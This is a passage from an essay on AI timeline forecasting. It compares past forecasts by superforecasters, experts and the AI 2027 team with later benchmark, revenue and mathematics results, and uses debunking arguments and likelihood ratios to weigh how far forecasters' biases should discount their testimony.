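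Even then, failing the test wouldn't be a sign of faith. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. A likely reason is that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, as *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. AI forecasters get weak evidence almost every week from new models and benchmark scores, so they may well change their dates too often for reasons unrelated to religion.

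### When sceptics move the line

Sceptics seldom predict a date, but they do say what AI can't do, and those claims have changed too. Patel gives a short history of such claims about mathematics. In 2023 people could say that a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 that it could barely solve any problems from a high school competition. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. When it began solving Paul Erdős's open problems in 2026, people suggested that nobody had seriously tried those problems, or that a similar solution was already in the literature. That autumn, it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

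Much of this record consists of descriptions of AI at the time, not failed predictions. Someone who said in 2023 that AI was bad at addition, for example, was right. That claim was a forecast only if the person meant that AI would stay bad at addition, or gave the weakness as a reason to think AGI was far off. It was also reasonable to check the suggestion about the Erdős problems.

The same test applies to sceptics who give probabilities. Suppose a sceptic gives AI a 10% chance of passing each of five exams within two years, and it passes them all. Each revision from 10% to 100% adds 0.81 to movement, so the total is 4.05, nine times the 0.45 that the sceptic should have expected. If the five results were independent, the chance of this would be one in 100,000. They probably aren't, because a single advance could let AI pass several exams, so the sceptic may have made one mistake rather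 than five. But if the sceptic then gives AI a 10% chance of passing a sixth exam, it is fairly easy to predict that this forecast will also be revised upward.

A fair list of tests has to include what AI still can't do, as well as what it did after people said it couldn't. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes AI's continued struggle to run a business, alongside soaring revenue and a mathematical breakthrough. Any sceptic who predicted that struggle deserves credit.

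In an essay that Patel quotes, Toby Ord, one of EA's founders, grants that AI is starting to automate proofs but sees very little evidence that it can "ask powerful questions" or find profound new fields of mathematics. He may be adopting a new standard because AI is starting to meet the old one, or the distinction may have mattered all along, since mathematicians have long valued new theories as well as proofs. It would be easier to tell if Ord, or anyone who agrees with him, named a result that would count as a powerful question from an AI and gave a probability of seeing one by 2028.

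### Patel changes sides

Patel is one of the few prominent doubters to have publicly reversed position. In the June 2025 essay "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner", Patel called AI models' inability to keep learning on the job a huge bottleneck. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel was still "moderately bearish in the short term" and asked why companies were training so many separate skills into their models if an AI that learned as people do was really close.

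Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

Besides the months of debate, Patel cites progress in mathematics as an important cause. Patel concedes that AI has done best where answers can be checked, and that it has mostly solved existing problems rather than invented theories. But AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method improves their models, which they can test, and they don't much care why it works. So this limitation may matter far less in AI research than in mathematics. Patel also cites METR, whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice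 as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI.

This looks more like honest revision than rationalisation. Patel stated the old view, gave the new one and explained what had changed. Someone protecting a reputation as a doubter would have had good reason not to change their view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still holds that weak learning makes current models less productive and that it is naive to expect GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work, but now claims that AI research can speed up anyway.

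Patel's revision could still be an overreaction. A solved Millennium Prize problem is vivid, and Patel's estimate moved by several years in three months, while the whole field was moving the same way. The argument also depends on AI research being as easy to check as mathematics, which is doubtful when experiments take weeks and a lot of computing power. However, Patel has made part of the forecast easy to grade. If AI is still clearly worse than the best human AI researchers by the end of 2028, the estimate of a couple of years will have been too short, and Patel will have to revise it publicly again.

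## How the forecasts have compared with events

Nobody can check Patel's estimate until the end of 2028, but many older forecasts can already be checked. If belief in superintelligence distorts forecasts by making people expect too much of AI, then AI should have improved more slowly than the believers predicted.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a fair comparison between superforecasters and specialists because both groups made their forecasts shortly before ChatGPT appeared. From June to October 2022, 169 people answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organizers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of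 experts, and the two argued and forecast again. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030 and, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, also rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

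| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more than the experts, who had far more ties to effective altruism. If the four results had been independent, the experts' probability for the full set would have been about 65 times the superforecasters'. But better language models raised all four scores, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. For any single result, the experts' probability was only two to four times as high.

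Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, although they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million respectively. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Someone who expected fast progress in every technology would show the same pattern, even with no special knowledge of AI.

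Across the 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. An educated sample of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. However, few of the questions were about AI benchmarks, so the experts could still have been more accurate than the superforecasters on AI.

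Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat extending the trend. This gives some support to forecasters who start by extending a trend, as the AI 2027 team did, but not to predicting that progress will outpace the trend.

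Past forecasts have underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, describes a test that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters predicted AI scores on benchmarks such as MATH. The actual scores fell in "the far right tail" of both groups' predictions. AI researchers also underestimated progress on practical skills. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027. In 2023, when AI may already have been able to do this, they predicted 2025.

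### People who expected AI soon

A survey by the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI progress, tests believers more directly. It collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, compares their median forecasts with the results.

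| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
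| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey's respondents didn't generally expect too much of AI. Their median forecast was too high on one of the five benchmarks, too low on two and almost exact on two. The FrontierMath forecast looks better than it was because two errors partly cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

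Respondents underestimated revenue more than anything else they forecast. The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, far below what the companies reached. Respondents could also give a range that they thought 80% likely to contain the answer, and only 58% of the revenue ranges did.

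The respondents did not always exaggerate danger. Their median forecast gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. But their forecast for the share of Americans most worried about technology was more than three times the actual figure. Because they think about AI every day, they may have assumed that the public soon would too.

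Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The second group predicted the benchmarks slightly better, but a gap that large would appear by chance about 39% of the time if the groups were equally good. This is one of the few direct tests of whether a belief in early AI distorts forecasts, and it found no clear effect on predictions for the next year. The test is limited because nine in ten respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, so it included few people who doubted that AI would arrive soon.

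Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, described a similar record in Planned Obsolescence, with forecasts that were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Cotra noted that people usually say the opposite about AI forecasters, that they underestimate test scores and overestimate usefulness.

### AI 2027 against the calendar

The AI 2027 team grades its scenario by comparing the pace of events with the pace it predicted. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the team published the scenario in April 2025, and in the scenario the leading company was worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that value in October, so two months of predicted progress took about six months, or roughly a third of the predicted pace.

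*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a more flattering 75%, but nearly half of the predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

Progress was slowest on SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Coding time horizons grew at almost exactly the pace in a typical run of the team's model with an early date, and at two-thirds of the pace shown by the incorrectly drawn curve on the team's website. The leading American companies were at most two months apart, compared with three to nine months in the scenario.

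In August 2026 the team raised its estimate of the pace to roughly 70–90%. This isn't strictly comparable with the earlier estimate, because the team had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Dropping the slow result on SWE-bench Verified would by itself have raised the figure, though dropping old predictions about computing power may have lowered it.

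The scenario's forecasts about governments and the public did worse than those about technology. It predicted that by the middle of 2026 China's leaders would have merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a national priority. The team saw no sign that this had happened. The scenario's largest numerical error was about how much attention the public pays to AI. The survey the team had chosen to measure this showed no increase. The team suspects that the survey was a poor measure, since AI seemed to be much more widely discussed than a year earlier. That may be true, but it is also a convenient explanation for a failed forecast. The AI Digest's respondents made the same kind of error about public concern, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

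Outsiders have also graded such forecasts. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, judged events to be about one month behind the scenario. This was more generous than the team's own figure of 65%, which implies a delay of about two months by then. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the eight major predictions in a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which predicted AGI by 2027. It counts three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that freely available models would fade in importance.

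The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer record. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. This 48% success rate is hard to interpret because it would be impressive for bold predictions but poor for obvious ones.

All the grades of AI 2027 cover only the part of the scenario in which AI improves at a fast but familiar rate. They don't test the unusual claim that AI will then take over AI research and reach superintelligence within about a year. That claim could be wrong even if everything the scenario predicts through 2026 is right.

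### What a broader panel expects

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked the same people for forecasts every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The four groups of experts gave very similar answers. The institute compared them in pairs and found statistically significant differences in 7.8% of the comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This is some evidence against the idea that people in the industry have much shorter timelines than everyone else, though only 20 of the industry members worked at the five leading companies.

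Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in each mainly non-physical occupation, can do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than a professional who outperforms 90% of their colleagues. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a human doing the same work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

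Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't. On that assumption, the experts put the chance of arrival at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the experts' figure reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the typical expert thinks AGI becomes more likely than not in about 2057. The same correction lowers their 25% chance by 2039 to 20%.

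The panel's expectations for AI have risen. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, which brought it close to the experts'. Several more upward revisions in a row would suggest that the panel was reacting too slowly.

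Some of the spring survey's short-range forecasts have already proved too cautious. When the survey opened, AI's best 80% time horizon on METR's coding tasks was about 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was most of the predicted increase with more than seven months left.

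The experts' longer forecast for the same measure fits badly with their short one. They expected it to more than double in the remaining eight months of 2026, from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, but then to take until 2030 to reach eight hours, which is only about one and a quarter further doublings. Some may have thought progress would stall, or that METR would struggle to measure such long tasks. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on this question, with the measure reaching eight hours in 2028.

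An earlier round of forecasts missed by more. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them, though no single model had solved more than one. The forecast was clearly too low, but because a few extra answers were enough to reach the score predicted for 2030, the result doesn't show that AI made five years of progress in a month.

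One widely quoted result from the panel was misreported. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match. It then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Critics on the EA Forum, including titotal, objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone certain that a quarter of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would answer 25%, even if they thought those experts would be wrong. Critics also complained that the slowest scenario was already ambitious. The institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The mistake doesn't affect the AGI dates, because that question asked for a probability.

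### Mathematics in 2026

The panel's forecasts about mathematics are the clearest example of events moving faster than moderates expected. In August and September 2025, the institute asked about the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. One had been solved in 25 years. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

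OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, in September 2026. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs. The Riemann hypothesis, like the Navier–Stokes problem, is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). AI helped to solve these two problems within about 14 months of a survey in which the typical expert gave a one-in-five chance of even a single solution by 2030.

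Some panellists gave low numbers because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, which they thought made the early dates almost impossible whatever AI could do. Others underestimated AI. They argued that the problems needed new concepts that current AI could not produce, or pointed to how rarely anyone had solved one.

Many of the panellists with high forecasts had relied on a company leader. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, perhaps within a year and a half. A rival company solved it first, about 20 months later. Hassabis, whose company sells AI, gave a more accurate forecast than the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying "anything serious" about any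 of the problems.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% were full solutions and 27% covered special cases, and most proved or disproved a general statement instead of just finding a counterexample. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average.

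The failures also matter when judging forecasts. The model fully solved roughly 6% of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI set it. A sceptic who had bet against it on every problem would have won about 94% of the bets but missed one of the largest advances in the history of mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but argued in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that anyone who dwells on this misunderstands how mathematical progress eventually benefits science and technology.

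AI also improved quickly on tests of unfamiliar problems. The ARC Prize Foundation released the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. At the time, people could solve all of it, and the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard version of the test and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

AI may now be as good at forecasting as the people who forecast its progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a disagreement between the statistician Nate Silver, who expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters. Good Judgment,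 a company that employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared current AI with human forecasts collected in 2024. The objection is reasonable, and the institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. But even if AI needs another year or two to catch up, Cowen's estimate will have been much closer than Silver's.

### Which way the errors ran

Forecasters mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, especially on problems with answers that people or computers can check. This was true of superforecasters, academic researchers and the broad expert panel. On hacking and computer use, it was true even of people who expected human-level AI by 2030. Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Few, if any, groups in these records had a typical forecast of AI's test scores that was far too high.

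The forecasts that expected change too early came mainly from people with very short timelines, and many concerned how the rest of the world would respond. They expected the public to worry, China's government to act and investors to raise valuations sooner than happened. AI 2027 also predicted events too early overall, and both its team and the AI Digest's respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Company leaders have a worse record on AGI itself. In December 2024 Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, but no such system existed by then. 80,000 Hours concludes that company leaders have been too optimistic but also among the most accurate about recent progress.

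On the benchmarks, believers' forecasts were no less accurate than doubters', which suggests that faith was not inflating forecasts of AI's abilities in general. Faith could still distort believers' views of what those scores will lead to, even if they are good at predicting next year's scores.

Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of AI 2027 and Ege Erdil, who could expect similar benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because Erdil thinks benchmarks measure less of what matters. RE-Bench consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. We therefore can't use a correct forecast of the RE-Bench score to determine which of them is right about when AI will do that research alone. The mathematical results have the same weakness as evidence, since proofs can be checked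 by computer, unlike work such as writing a business plan. They do show that AI's supposed lack of original ideas is a weaker reason for doubting it than it seemed in 2025.

Forecasts of disaster are even further from being settled. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by accuracy and found no consistent difference between the views of the most and least accurate groups about catastrophe. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. The data therefore don't support trusting the experts on extinction because they were better at predicting AI's exam results, or trusting the superforecasters because of their record on elections.

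A few years without a disaster also provide very little evidence about which forecasts are right. In the institute's 2023 study of people who disagreed about AI risk, the concerned group ended with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. If that risk is spread evenly over the period, it comes to about 1% by December 2026. The concerned group's estimate therefore implied about a 99% chance of no catastrophe by then, and the sceptics' estimate implied nearly 100%, so the absence of one hardly favours either group.

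One of the tournament questions that will be settled in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The answer could show which group was closer on the arrival of AGI, but not whether AGI would be safe. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity, according to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

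## How much the objection should change one's own estimate

Most readers can't test an unreleased AI model or rebuild a timelines model, so they rely partly on what forecasters tell them. If hope, fear or loyalty affects what forecasters say, readers should rely on them less. But that bias wouldn't show that superintelligence is unlikely. The more a reader's estimate came from trusting forecasters rather than from evidence anyone can check, the more it should change.

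### When the origin of a belief matters

People commit the genetic fallacy when they reject a claim merely because of how someone came to believe it. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) gives the example of a suggestion that Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. Even if the suggestion is right, anyone who wants to reject those views still has to find a fault in Marx's reasons for them.

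In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for a common form of this mistake: assuming that opponents are wrong and explaining how they came to be wrong, without refuting them. He named it after the imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone. A critic commits Bulverism by explaining belief in superintelligence as a substitute for religion before showing that the belief is mistaken, and so does a safety advocate who attributes every doubt to denial.

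Lewis also imagined doing his accounts and finding that he had a large balance at the bank. A friend who suspects wishful thinking can only find out by checking the sum, and if the sum is right, Lewis's psychology doesn't matter. But if the friend couldn't see the figures and had only Lewis's word, Lewis's wish to be rich would be a fair reason for doubt. AI forecasts rest partly on arithmetic that anyone can redo, such as the calculations in a published timelines model, and partly on hunches that can't be checked this way, such as how soon AI will learn to manage a large project.

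The cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of his belief that Tom has a baby boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, usually a boy's name.

A debunking argument has to show that a belief has the wrong kind of cause. Kahane's version has two premises. The first is that a certain process explains why the person holds the belief, and the second is that this process is "off track", meaning it doesn't track the truth. If both are true, the belief is unjustified. The simplest case is someone who tosses a coin to decide what to believe. Kahane's more lifelike example is a mother who admires whatever her son does and would admire the opposite just as much.

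The first premise is harder to establish than critics of AI forecasters often assume, because every belief has some irrelevant causes, so finding one is not enough. Kahane suggests that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Similarly, a lost faith or a love of science fiction may explain why someone started reading about superintelligence without explaining why they now expect it by 2035. They may have found good reasons afterwards. The debunking argument succeeds only if whatever first drew them to the subject also determined which reasons they found convincing.

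The objection is strongest where people have only intuition to go on, so evidence of bias should reduce confidence in an estimate of the chance of disaster more than in a forecast of next year's test scores.

Even a successful debunking argument is, in Kahane's words, "purely negative". A belief formed by tossing a coin may still be true. Debunking can also undermine both sides of a dispute, for example if one person expects superintelligence because they long for it and another denies it because they can't bear the thought.

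Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* describes reasoning that uses the best explanation of why a belief exists to conclude that the belief is probably true. For example, someone might argue that so many people who study AI expect superintelligence that they must have good reason to. A critic can fairly answer with a different explanation of why these people agree.

Kahane repeats an example from the philosopher Tim Mulgan in which selection offers another explanation for a consensus. Most philosophers think a thought experiment about a machine that supplies pleasant experiences refutes hedonism, the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates aren't convinced, but few of those become philosophers, so the consensus partly reflects who stayed. If people who expect little from AI seldom join the field, agreement within it is weaker evidence for the same reason, though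 this doesn't make its members' arguments any better or worse.

### What a forecaster's word is worth

Probability theory gives a way to say how much weaker the evidence becomes. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence will arrive by 2035, then hears a forecaster say that it will. The reader should ask how likely the forecaster was to say so if it is true, and how likely if it is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and

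new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the starting estimate is a 10% chance that superintelligence will arrive soon, or odds of 1 to 9. A careful forecaster says "soon" with probability 0.8 when it is true and 0.2 when it is false. Hearing that forecast multiplies the odds by the ratio of those probabilities, which is 4, and raises the estimate to about 31%. An enthusiast who says "soon" with probability 0.95 when it is true and 0.7 when it is false has a ratio of about 1.36, which raises the estimate to about 13%. A believer who would say "soon" regardless has a ratio of 1, which leaves the estimate at 10%.

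| Speaker | Statement | Probability of saying it if true that superintelligence is near | Probability of saying it if false | Reader's estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful forecaster | "Soon" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% |
| Enthusiast | "Soon" | 0.95 | 0.7 | 13% |
| Believer who would say it regardless | "Soon" | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Enthusiast | "Not soon" | 0.05 | 0.3 | 2% |
| Habitual doubter | "Not soon" | 0.7 | 0.95 | 8% |
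| Habitual doubter | "Soon" | 0.3 | 0.05 | 40% |

A reader who raised their estimate from 10% to 31% because they trusted a forecaster who said "soon" should return to 10% on learning that the forecaster would have said so whatever the evidence. They have no reason to go lower, because the forecaster's bias removes the forecast's support for the claim but isn't evidence against it.

A forecast of "soon" would be evidence against the claim only if the forecaster were *more* likely to say it when the claim was false. This could happen if a company close to a breakthrough kept quiet to avoid alerting its rivals, while a company that had stalled talked about superintelligence to raise money. If a company said "soon" with probability 0.5 when the claim was true and 0.7 when it was false, hearing the forecast should lower the estimate to about 7%. But a critic would have to show that the company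 behaved this way, and pointing out a resemblance to religion doesn't do that.

The starting estimate should be what the reader would think without the believers' testimony, but few people have such an estimate because they have been hearing about AI for years. If someone's estimate rose from 5% to 10% after listening to a series of podcasts with believers, the 10% already includes the effect of their testimony. This person should return to 5% if the guests would have said the same things whether or not they were true. The objection can therefore justify a large reduction for people who took their estimate mostly from the community.

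A forecast is more informative when it goes against the forecaster's known bias. An enthusiast who says "not soon" lowers the estimate to about 2%. In 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast to later dates, and readers had more reason to take notice of that than of his original forecast of 2027. A habitual doubter who says "soon" raises the estimate to 40%, so Patel's change of mind deserves more weight than the same forecast from someone who had always made it. But it deserves less weight than the figure in the table implies if Patel was following a change of mood across the field.

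Many weakly informative opinions can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Ten independent enthusiasts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.36, would raise an estimate of 10% to about 70%. If they had influenced one another so much that their views were worth only two independent opinions, they would raise it to about 17%. Showing that all ten learned from the same few people would therefore change the estimate more than showing that each is rather biased.

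All these probabilities are invented, and the hardest to estimate is how often someone says "soon" when that is false. Past forecasts help where there are enough of them. On short-range benchmark questions, people who expected AGI early did about as well as people who expected it later, which is a reason to trust the two groups about equally there. Nobody has a comparable record on superintelligence.

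### Evidence that anyone can check

Suppose the same reader, starting again from 10%, learns of a public measurement instead. The chance of seeing this result is 60% if superintelligence is near and 10% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9 and the estimate rises to 40%. It rises by the same amount whether an effective altruist, a chief executive or a sceptic reports the result, as long as outsiders can check it.

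People can still disagree about the ratio. A sceptic might think the result had a 30% chance of appearing even if superintelligence was far away, in which case the ratio would be 2 and the estimate would rise only to 18%. Readers have to estimate the ratio themselves or use someone else's, and if they use a believer's ratio of 6, they are relying on testimony again.

It is easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the careful forecaster sees the measurement and announces that superintelligence will come soon. A reader who multiplies the odds by 6 for the measurement and again by 4 for the forecaster gets 73%. But if the forecaster knows nothing else, anyone who had seen the measurement could have predicted the announcement, and the estimate should stay at the 40% given by the measurement alone. If the forecaster does know something else, the reader should add only that information. For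 example, once the measurement is known, the forecaster might say "soon" with probability 0.9 if superintelligence is coming soon and 0.75 if it is not. The announcement then multiplies the odds by a further 1.2, raising the estimate to 44%.

When a striking test result comes out and a dozen commentators shorten their timelines in response, a reader who follows all of them may feel that thirteen pieces of evidence have arrived in a week, even though the commentators are reacting to the same result. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by ignoring a measurement because believers are excited about it. Effective altruists may have paid for a test, but if other people can run it and get the same score, the funders' beliefs are no reason to lower one's estimate back to 10%.

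Selective reporting is a better reason for suspicion, because it can make accurate results misleading. Suppose an organisation runs five independent tests of the kind just described and publishes only a striking result. The chance that at least one of the five is striking is about 99% if superintelligence is near and 41% if it isn't. The ratio between these chances is 2.4, compared with 6 for a single test, so the reader's estimate should rise to 21% instead of 40%. If the organisation ran twenty tests, the estimate should rise only to about 11%.

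Hiding the failures can reverse the direction of the evidence, even if nobody lied or made an error in any of the tests. If only one of the five tests gave a striking result, and the organisation published all five, the reader should *lower* the estimate to about 2.5%. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, makes a similar point about witnesses. A wise juror knows that a lawyer will look for experts who favour the lawyer's side, so the juror may discount an expert's testimony without thinking that the expert is biased.

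Readers can correct for selection if they know how many attempts there were. OpenAI's mathematical results, for example, are easier to interpret because readers know how often the model failed. Selection can also happen when no organisation hides its failures, because people share a startling success more readily than a dull failure. A sceptic who collects only AI's most embarrassing mistakes misleads readers in the same way.

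### The argument from failed apocalypses

Some critics argue from history rather than from the forecasters' motives. People have predicted disaster from new inventions many times, and the world has survived. *The Doomers Were Right* (2025) sums up the argument as a warning that the path is "lined with skulls of would be doomsayers", and notes that the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee. Briggs's comparison with prophecies of a coming god is a version of this argument.

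The example of coffee shows only that some fears are groundless. The example is also doubtful, because rulers feared that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and some revolutionaries did organise in them. To estimate how often warnings come true, someone would have to choose a sample of warnings without knowing how they turned out. The sample should include real dangers that people worried about too little, such as tobacco and leaded petrol.

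Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) gives a more serious list. After the First World War, many thinkers expected the next war to destroy civilization. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that another war would wipe out European civilization, mainly through attacks from the air. Later fears included lethal fallout from nuclear war, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter (in which soot from burning cities blocks the sun) and a planet too hot to live on. The article accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning and must be evaluated separately, but suggests that people want technological apocalypses more than the evidence warrants.

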